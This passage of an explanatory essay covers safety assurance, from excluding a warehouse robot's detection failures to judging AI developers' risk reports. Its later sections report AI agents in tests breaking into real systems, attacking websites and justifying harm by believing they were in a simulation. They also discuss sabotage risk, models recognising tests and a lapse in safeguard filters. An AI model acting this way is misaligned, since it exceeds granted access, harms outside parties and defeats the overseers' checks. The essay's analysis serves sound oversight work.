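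The miss stays on the list of failure modes, but its effect changes from "the robot hits the person" to "the scanner stops the robot". The analyst can even assume that the network misses everyone who crouches. Suppose 1,000 robots running day and night each meet a crouching person twice a day. Suppose also that the scanner and brakes fail dangerously once in ten million hours, and that each robot tests them once a day by driving up to a post. A fault then lasts 12 hours on average before the test finds it, so the chance that the protection is out of action at any moment is:

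12 / 10,000,000 = 1.2 in a million

With 2,000 encounters a day, some robot in the fleet would fail to stop about once in 14 months. If the network missed only 1 crouching person in 10,000, and its misses were independent of scanner faults, this would happen about once in 11,000 years.

The second figure is valid only if the camera and the scanner fail independently, which is doubtful. Both could fail when a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, expect a separately developed second system, such as another network, to increase safety significantly. But they think it would add less confidence, because nobody can say how much it helps in a particular case.

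They have more faith in what they call a guard, a simple, well-tested device that checks the main system while it runs. A guard is appropriate when checking a result is easier than producing it. Nuclear engineers, for instance, protect a reactor using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking every detail of the core. Similarly, "Is anything within 1.5 m?" is much easier to answer than "Is that shape a person?"

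A guard can still protect against the wrong hazard. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to build the system to its specification. Investigators have traced the accidents to the safety requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. For the robot, somebody has to check whether a beam 20 cm above the floor would hit a worker kneeling on a pallet and leaning into the aisle. A guard can also create hazards. A sudden stop could throw the load off the robot, and frequent stops for stray cardboard might tempt the owner to shrink the protective zone.

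People often call protection of this kind a guardrail, but they use the same word for extra training or filters inside the AI. The difference matters here because training the detector on more pictures of crouching people would leave the robot dependent on the same detector. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on such adjustments to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces a study that examines whether the concept of guardrails is too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk.

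### Restrict where and how the robot works

The warehouse owner could fence off the robots' aisles and fit gates that cut the robots' power when opened. Nobody would then be in front of a moving robot, so it wouldn't matter whether the detector detects people who crouch. The engineers could analyse the gate switch the same way they would analyse the saw's, but the owner would lose the shared aisles that were the reason for buying a robot with a camera.

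Painted lines and staff training cost less but are weaker grounds for excluding the failure mode. If people step over the line 50 times a year in each of 40 warehouses, and 1 in 20 of them crouches to pick something up, there are still 100 encounters a year. A lower speed helps more reliably if the motor's own electronics enforce it. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot stops within about 12 cm, so a touch-sensitive bumper could do the scanner's job.

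Some restrictions work only if the robot can detect that it has left the permitted conditions. If the maker has tested the detector only in good light, a simple light sensor can check that condition. But if a second network is needed to determine whether the aisle looks normal, it will make errors too, as the National Academies warn. They describe a similar problem with detectors of unfamiliar objects. A network learns only the features its training task requires, so it may not register a new kind of object as new. The robot's network might classify a worker under a grey tarpaulin as floor.

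The National Academies also recommend that a machine act cautiously when its network's confidence is low, for example by slowing down and taking a closer look. This works only if that confidence is well calibrated. The machine would slow down for a half-hidden worker whom the network rated as 60% likely to be a person, but not if the network classified the worker as a box with high confidence.

### Prove a property for a limited set of inputs

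Engineers can prove some statements about a trained network mathematically. They start with a picture x in which the network finds the crouching person. The proof shows that it would also find the person in every picture x′ that differs from x by no more than a small amount ε (epsilon):

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The result covers every picture within the limit, including those nobody has tested, and needs no failure rate. Only this one of the five arguments can exclude a miss on the basis of how the network itself works.

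Unfortunately, the limit excludes almost everything that happens in a warehouse. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the proof holds for ε = 1. If the same worker puts on a darker jacket, and 10,000 pixels each change by 0.3, the difference is:

√(10,000 × 0.3²) = 30

That is thirty times the limit. Moving the camera half a metre to the left would also change thousands of pixels.

According to the National Academies, such proofs cover only highly restrictive sets of inputs, and the methods do not scale to large networks. The network may also lack the property to be proved. On a well-established test with deliberately altered pictures, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70%. More fundamentally, engineers cannot state the property they want, because nobody knows how to write "there is a person in this picture" as a mathematical condition on the pixels.

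Proofs are more useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. If a network chooses the robot's speed from the distance to an obstacle and the weight of the load, the engineers can write "when the obstacle is nearer than 1.5 m, the speed is zero" and have a program check that this holds over the whole range of inputs. They can do the same for the conventional software that passes the scanner's signal to the brakes. Both proofs assume that the distance measurement is correct.

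### Bound the miss rate by testing

By the rule of three, if the robot meets 30,000 crouching people without a miss, the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The encounters have to be independent and representative of those in use, and it is easy to count them wrongly:

- A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 30,000 pictures in 17 minutes. If they come from 200 encounters, the bound is about 1.5%.
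- If the 30,000 encounters include everyone the robot meets and 1 person in 500 crouches, only 60 of them count. The bound for crouching people is then about 5%.
- If 40 volunteers crouch 750 times each, and clothing and build decide whether the detector sees them, the test contains only 40 independent trials and the bound is about 7%.

A team that stages 60 proper encounters an hour needs about 63 eight-hour days for 30,000. The result would still not justify an exclusion, because at 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, the fleet of 1,000 robots could miss somebody every five days. To match the scanner's 1.2 in a million, the team would need 2.5 million encounters without a miss, which would take about 20 years.

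Collecting representative test data is harder than collecting a lot of it. The National Academies suggest starting from a catalogue of scenarios, each with its own accuracy target, instead of aiming for a good average. A separate team should collect the test data and change the backgrounds of pictures to check that the network has not learned an accidental pattern. Separate targets require more data, however. If "crouching in dim light" and nine similar scenarios each need a bound of 1 in 10,000, the total rises to 300,000 encounters. The National Academies also point out that nobody can check before release whether the data vary in all the ways that will matter.

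Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic and think random testing and other methods that treat the network as a closed box give "very low confidence". In their terms, "no misses in 30,000 staged encounters" is a measured claim, and the useful claim is that the robot will rarely miss workers in its customers' warehouses. Connecting the two requires a theory. Their verdict seems too harsh for a fixed detector with one narrow job, since statistical testing worked for the Sizewell B protection software, though that software had a modest target and a backup.

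A scanner also makes it much easier to collect good evidence. Whenever it stops a robot for a person the network did not report, the robot can save the pictures for review. The fleet would meet 30,000 crouching people in 15 days of normal work, with the scanner in place throughout. The count of missed people would leave out anyone whom both the camera and the scanner missed, so the maker would also need accident reports.

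### Argue from an earlier model

Suppose the maker's previous robot encountered 500,000 crouching workers without a known miss. The new robot has the same type of network and camera, and its developers trained the network on twice as many pictures. If the old record applied to the new detector, it would suggest a miss rate below 6 in a million.

When a network is retrained, nobody can tell from the design which behaviours have carried over. If the added training pictures show mostly people standing, for example, the new network might be worse at detecting people who crouch. A long record for the old network is a reason to expect good results from the new one, but the new one still needs to be tested.

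Similarity is more useful when engineers measure it. They can run the new network in the background on the old robots, where it receives the same input but controls nothing, and compare the two networks' outputs. If the outputs differ for 12 of 30,000 crouching people, an engineer can review all 12 cases in an afternoon. This comparison tests the new network directly, so its strength as evidence comes more from the 30,000 encounters than from the networks' similarity. It cannot reveal a person both networks miss, which is a real possibility if the developers reused the old training pictures.

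### What the rules and guidance ask for

The most important law for the robot is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

Under the Regulation, the maker must identify the hazards of intended use and foreseeable misuse, then estimate each risk from its severity and probability. Workers obviously crouch in warehouses, so an assessment that left out crouching workers because no miss rate was available would be incomplete. The maker must first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what remains, so a sign telling people not to crouch cannot replace a scanner.

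Errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. If a component of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. The detector seems unlikely to meet this second requirement on its own, because a network gives no signal when it fails to detect a person. The Regulation allows for objectives that the state of the art cannot reach, but the maker must then come as close to them as possible.

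It is less clear whether an outside body must assess the detector. The European Union requires such an assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. The robot's detector learned during development but no longer changes, so it does not fit either description well. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the law does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms, and thinks the term covers more than many technologists assume. Gowling WLG expects any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function to need the assessment, and a cautious maker would plan for it.

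In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed AI in machinery from the scope of most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Until then, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet, although the general safety requirements still apply in full.

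Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards used to do. EUROGIP is more neutral, saying that the legislator meant to reorganise the duties and that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers will have general duties but no detailed requirements for AI for about a year and a half.

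The change also clarified what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the term covers AI whose failure could endanger people, but not AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. If the scanner provides all the protection and the camera only helps the robot plan smoother routes, the maker can reasonably argue that the detector is not a safety component. That argument fails if the risk assessment relies even partly on the detector, as the figure of once in 11,000 years does.

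Technical guidance is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, for using conventional safety functions to protect against AI-controlled equipment, and for using AI to design safety functions. A robot that relies on its detector for safety falls in the first group, and a robot with a scanner falls in the second. ISO/IEC is preparing a successor with the same scope, TS 22440. Its first part is to contain requirements, which are not allowed in a technical report.

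Two other documents are written for road vehicles, but a robot maker can use their approach. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken. In its terms, the crouching worker would be a triggering condition and the network's blind spot would be a functional insufficiency. The developer has to search for such combinations and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from combinations that nobody has found. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to AI in vehicles. Under it, the developer should give a reasoned safety argument that also covers the training and test data.

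According to the National Academies, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products based on safety cases, requires evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim. Excluding the failure to detect a crouching worker amounts to claiming that the detector will not miss one, so the exclusion needs the same support. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording each doubt in the safety case as a "defeater". The doubt that the detector may miss a crouching person would then stay in the case until somebody refuted it or accepted it as a remaining risk.

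| Document | Status in late 2026 | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027; detailed AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Machinery sold in the EU |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | AI and safety functions in general |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on a draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | The same |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Road vehicles |
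| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Autonomous products, including trucks |

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains why engineers have no simple procedure to follow here. Developers build AI with methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so they cannot show compliance in the usual way and need other arguments. The IET recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large.

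### When the model changes

A few months after launch, the developers retrain the detector to recognise a new type of trolley. The National Academies consider such updates unavoidable wherever machines keep encountering new things, because someone has to collect examples of each and retrain the network. Each update may invalidate some of the arguments about crouching people.

| Argument | What remains valid | What the engineers have to do |
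|---|---|---|
| Scanner | All of it, if the network cannot change the speed limit, protective zone or brakes | Confirm that it cannot, and repeat a stopping test |
| Fence and gate | All of it | Retest any network that judges whether conditions are normal |
| Proof | The stated property and the method | Run the proof again; it may fail for some pictures |
| Test of 30,000 encounters | The test course and the recordings | Test the new version from zero |
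| Earlier model | The old version's record, as a reason for optimism | Compare the two versions on the same people |

The first two arguments hold because they do not depend on the network's internal numbers, but a change in the robot's behaviour could still weaken them. If the new version drives closer to the racks to save time, people will step out in front of it at shorter distances, and a 1.5 m zone may no longer be enough.

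Replaying recordings saves the cost of staging every encounter again, but repeated use makes the test unreliable. A detector that misses exactly 1 crouching person in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 encounters. If the developers try 20 such versions whose misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The developers would then release that version as if it had met the bound. To prevent this, the testing team can keep some recordings secret and use them only once, to test the version that the developers intend to release.

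An AI component becomes less similar to the originally tested version with each update. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that each update is no worse than the last at detecting crouching people. If their doubts are independent, the chance that none of ten updates made detection worse is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Comparing each version with the original test results, as well as with the previous version, prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed.

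The engineers also need to know which software version was running when something went wrong. Under the new machinery rules, a robot must be able to identify its installed safety software at all times, and a log of the versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. The IET wants the same control over training data and third-party code, since a change in either can alter the detector even if no one works on the robot itself.

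The legal threshold for a "substantial modification" is a poor guide to when engineers should reopen the entry. The European Union limits the term to changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain additional protection. A manufacturer's planned update falls outside that definition, even if it halves the detector's ability to detect crouching people.

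## Judging a developer's claim that a general-purpose model will not fail in a given way

The maker of the warehouse robot could fit a scanner and stop depending on the network, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has no such fix for most failures, because the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about biology. The developer still has to decide whether the model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. Nobody has a failure rate for this, and a single failure could be a catastrophe, so some developers publish a written judgement.

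Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model and, every few months, a risk report covering all of its models. A reader can treat both as exclusion records and look for the exact claim, its ground, the evidence, the conditions under which the claim holds and what outsiders have checked.

### Four grounds for the same reassurance

"The model will not do this" can rest on four different grounds, and each can turn out to be wrong in its own way.

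| Ground | Example | What supports it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | It lacks the skill to replace a leading weapons specialist | Tests in which skilled people tried hard to get it to | Someone finds a better way to prompt or equip it |
| Safeguards prevent it | Filters block requests about known weapons | Attacks on the filters, and checks that they run on every route | A route without filters |
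| The model is not disposed to do it | It does not secretly work against its developer | Tests of behaviour, studies of the model's internals | It behaves differently in real use |
| It has not happened so far | Nobody has found a serious way round the safeguards | A long record and a reliable way of noticing failures | Nobody would have noticed |

A developer's claim that a model will not fail in a given way is strongest when the model lacks the skill that the failure requires, because an attacker cannot draw out a skill the model does not have. This reason is also the first to stop holding, because developers are trying to make the next model more capable. If the claim rests on a filter, engineers can test the filter, but only against the ways of getting past it that they know about. A claim about the model's disposition is harder to check, because nobody can point to the mechanism that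 prevents the behaviour.

### One threshold treated as reached, the next excluded

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic declines to rule out one danger but rules out another. It uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known kind of weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

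Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, states that it is difficult to be fully confident about whether the model has the CB-1 ability. Anthropic assumes that it does and relies on filters, access controls and a bounty for people who find weaknesses. Makers of medical devices reason in the same way when they set the probability of a software failure to 1.

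Anthropic excludes the failure mode for CB-2 on the ground that the model is not capable of it. The following record sets out that judgement in the same form as the record for the saw's bracket. The conditions of validity are inferences from the evidence.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The model replaces the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon |
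| Ground | The model cannot do it |
| Evidence | Results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1; several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses remain |
| Conditions of validity | This version of the model; no way of prompting or equipping it that works much better than those the testers tried; rare expertise really is the main obstacle |
| If the judgement is wrong | Expanded biological safeguards apply anyway |

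The evidence is largely an argument from similarity, so a reader needs the Mythos 5.1 card to judge it. That card lists weaknesses including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and occasional misreporting of published findings. Experts also scored how much the model helped them, from 0 for nothing beyond a textbook to 4 for the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

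No expert gave a 4, but that is weak evidence from a small panel. If ten experts had scored the model and none had given a 4, up to 26% of all such experts might still give one, at 95% confidence.

In one exercise, however, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

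The task was defensive, and all five biologists were already highly trained, so the result does not show that the model has reached CB-2. But CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists, so the result is still relevant. Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty", which seems right. It had already said in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that the same judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The extra safeguards therefore matter a good deal, because they reduce the harm if the judgement is wrong.

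The least secure condition in the table is that rare expertise is the main obstacle to an attack. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold from a model that could "significantly help" attackers to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a weakening. He argues that a shortage of top virologists is only one of many barriers that together make an attack hard, and that an attacker may not need a top virologist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but maintains that they do not meet the new threshold.

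This resembles NASA's decision to count only broken turbine blades as failures, after cracked ones had appeared. In Anthropic's defence, "significantly help" is vague enough that almost any good research assistant might qualify, and the new wording gives testers something more definite to look for. But "not reached" in September is weaker reassurance than it was under the old definition, and readers who compare only the verdicts will miss that.

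### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI handled a similar question differently in August 2026. Its safety framework has a "critical" level for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the critical level.

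OpenAI would not rule out the capability, so the stricter controls were in place before the classification was settled. Declining to rule out a capability takes only a reasonable doubt, whereas a developer who claims that a model lacks one has to show that the testers would have found it. The machinery standard's pessimistic default for missing data follows the same principle.

The phrase "cannot rule out" gives no indication of how likely a capability is, since it is equally true at a probability of 1% and at 90%. If a developer used it for every model and every danger, readers would learn nothing from it, and the staff who had to apply the controls might stop taking it seriously. The phrase is meaningful only if the developer does rule out the capability for other models, and changes what people may do with a model when it cannot.

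### What a trial with no clear effect can exclude

Developers sometimes have experimental results to cite. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work through biology laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with a language model (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%).

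With only nine successes in total, chance plays a large part in this result, so it does not show that AI is no help to novices. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The trial is therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

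Hong and colleagues got more information from the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They pooled these tasks and estimated that a novice with a language model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a tenfold improvement on such a task very unlikely, but a doubling is still quite possible.

Small gains on single tasks can also compound. Suppose a project requires three tasks to succeed in sequence, and each task's chance of success is independent of the others. If a model makes each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely to succeed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people attempt such a project and how often they succeed without help, and the trial was not designed to measure either.

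The result holds only for novices using mid-2025 models. A developer could fairly cite it as a limit on how much those models helped, but should not extend it to a model released in September 2026. People have also had another year to learn how to use these tools.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that a model causes a catastrophe because it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated it "very low". Anthropic argued that the earlier Fable 5 had received the same rating and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the rating to "low", which the Opus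 5.5 system card repeats.

The change followed incidents in which models being tested broke into real computer systems. According to The Next Web, Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Senior people in the company disagreed about whether to raise it.

Surprising incidents are a good reason to raise a risk rating even when the argument for the rating has not changed. The total risk includes the chance that the argument is wrong, and such incidents raise that chance even before anybody has found the flaw. On this view Anthropic was right to raise the rating, but it is harder to say whether one step was enough.

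The August report breaks the argument into eight main claims, seven of which give a likelihood or a level of risk in words. According to the report, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model does have such misalignment, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on the "very unlikely" estimate being right.

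Anthropic gives four lines of argument for its claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", much as nuclear engineers do for the claim that a reactor vessel will not fail. It concludes that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and reaches the same conclusion from its tests of the current ones. It concludes "somewhat unlikely" from each of the other two, which are experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the training it actually used.

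Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means that an argument would miss a misaligned model 1 time in 5, and "somewhat unlikely" 2 times in 5. If the four arguments fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0064, or about 1 in 160

If the current tests and the experience with earlier models share a weakness and tend to fail together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. A shared weakness is easy to imagine, since both rest on how models behaved when people were watching. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

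The first claim, about covert capabilities, can also be true of one release and not the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, but did not think this raised the risk above "low". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues more broadly that some of Anthropic's reassuring verdicts rest on comparisons or tests that the company's own findings put in doubt, although this does not show that the model is unsafe.

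### What models did without permission

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, all reported that models had acted outside the limits set for them.

- OpenAI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had probed US government websites, and that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access.
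- Anthropic found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.
- AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5 during its own cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such events are to count. The company's researchers first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August they went through a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

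Three cases in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, but neither figure is a failure rate. The larger search included all kinds of records in which a break-in was never likely, which lowered the figure without making the models any safer. All four cases came from tests built by one outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many test runs had that connection and gave the model a reason to use it.

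The incidents disprove the assumption that these tests were isolated. They do not show that anyone had considered a faulty connection and judged it improbable, so they should not be called failed exclusions. They also do not directly refute the "very low" rating, which concerned catastrophes. They do count against the idea that the company would soon have noticed such a failure, since the January case took about seven months to find. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest case then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

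The same letter quotes Anthropic's account of how one model recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Believing it was in a test helped the model justify doing real harm, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic had told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. The misconfiguration and the model's reasoning both seem to have been necessary, since a model that stopped at its own correct conclusion would have done no damage despite the faulty connection.

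AISI has measured something closer to a rate. In September it reported on a simulation in which models could attack targets outside their assigned task, though nobody had asked them to. A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

These figures are enough to reject the argument that this failure can be set aside because the model is not disposed to behave this way. They do not predict how often Astra would do this for a customer, because the filters were off and AISI had chosen the situation. They also show how an argument from similarity can go wrong, since the newer model did it more than four times as often as the older one. The lower rate would have been easy to miss, because a tester who ran Sol only ten times would have had a 52% chance of seeing no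 attack.

### A safeguard that was not running

Anthropic relies on filters to protect against known weapons. It disclosed in its August report that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Because of this common cause failure, the usual review could not reveal the problem.

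Anthropic later used one of its models to search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring if the search would have flagged a dangerous conversation. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real risk, but it now considers itself more likely to have other gaps of the same kind.

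Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. It now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has corrected its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". Because the platforms were missing from the analysis, nobody had judged the gap improbable. A reader of a claim based on safeguards should therefore ask for a list of every way to reach the model, including those for staff, contractors and testers, with the date when someone last checked that the filters were running on each.

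Publishing this document makes Anthropic look worse than a developer that never looked for problems. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), Mowshowitz calls the document a moderately positive sign on balance, if the company is not leaving out the worst. Another developer's silence amounts to a claim that nothing has happened so far, which is very weak evidence unless that developer has looked for failures.

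### What the outside reviewers could see

Outside review ranges from reading a finished document to examining the data behind it. METR's work on Anthropic's reports covers much of that range.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer can reject an argument without believing its conclusion is false, and one who does so gives the reader more information than one who only signs off on the report.

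*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August rating of "low". The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in the report's reasoning but not facts that the report omits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers state that their conclusions did not change.

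For the section on automated research, METR had much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. A developer can therefore be right that the risk is low but wrong to say that the model has not reached the threshold.

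A brief mention of outside testing can make the testing sound more extensive than it was. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that its own assessment of automated research was consistent with METR's findings. In a statement later in the card, METR describes ten working days of access, a small number of tests, an interview and information from Anthropic. METR adds that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

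Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review the August report. The Next Web reports that the model, an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal documents, took 24 minutes. It judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the removal of an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them, and they are useful because other people can check them. The model's general approval is weaker evidence, because the report was about whether models like it can be trusted.

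The trust that oversees Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but by August it had not done so. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned in the autumn and said the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough. This is a reason to prefer conclusions that outsiders have been able to test, though it does not refute any particular judgement in those reports.

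### Whether numbers would be better than words

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk. They may give the estimate in numbers, words or both. The format can be a single word, such as "moderate", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Signatories must also define measurable levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for weak tests and for abilities that emerge later. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework is designed to meet.

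One reason to state probabilities as numbers is that people interpret words for them differently. Sherman Kent, who led the writing of US intelligence estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how his office had once warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be invaded. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The change from "very low" to "low" reported in the Mythos 5.1 card's summary is similarly ambiguous. The estimated risk could have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 1% to 2%, and those changes would call for quite different responses.

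Numerical estimates also let people compare a risk with a limit and find out later who was right. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. A developer can learn from these figures that the experts expected the safeguards to remove most of the added risk, which would not have been clear from words like "low" and "somewhat higher".

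The same survey supplies an argument for the other side. Most of the experts thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but when the institute had the comparison made, a model available in April 2025 already did. If the experts were so wrong about something that others could check within months, their 1.5% estimate, which nobody can check in the same way, deserves little trust. Experts also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Opponents of numerical estimates also fear that people will repeat a figure without its caveats. The NASA managers' figure for the shuttle misled people more than admitting "we do not know" would have.

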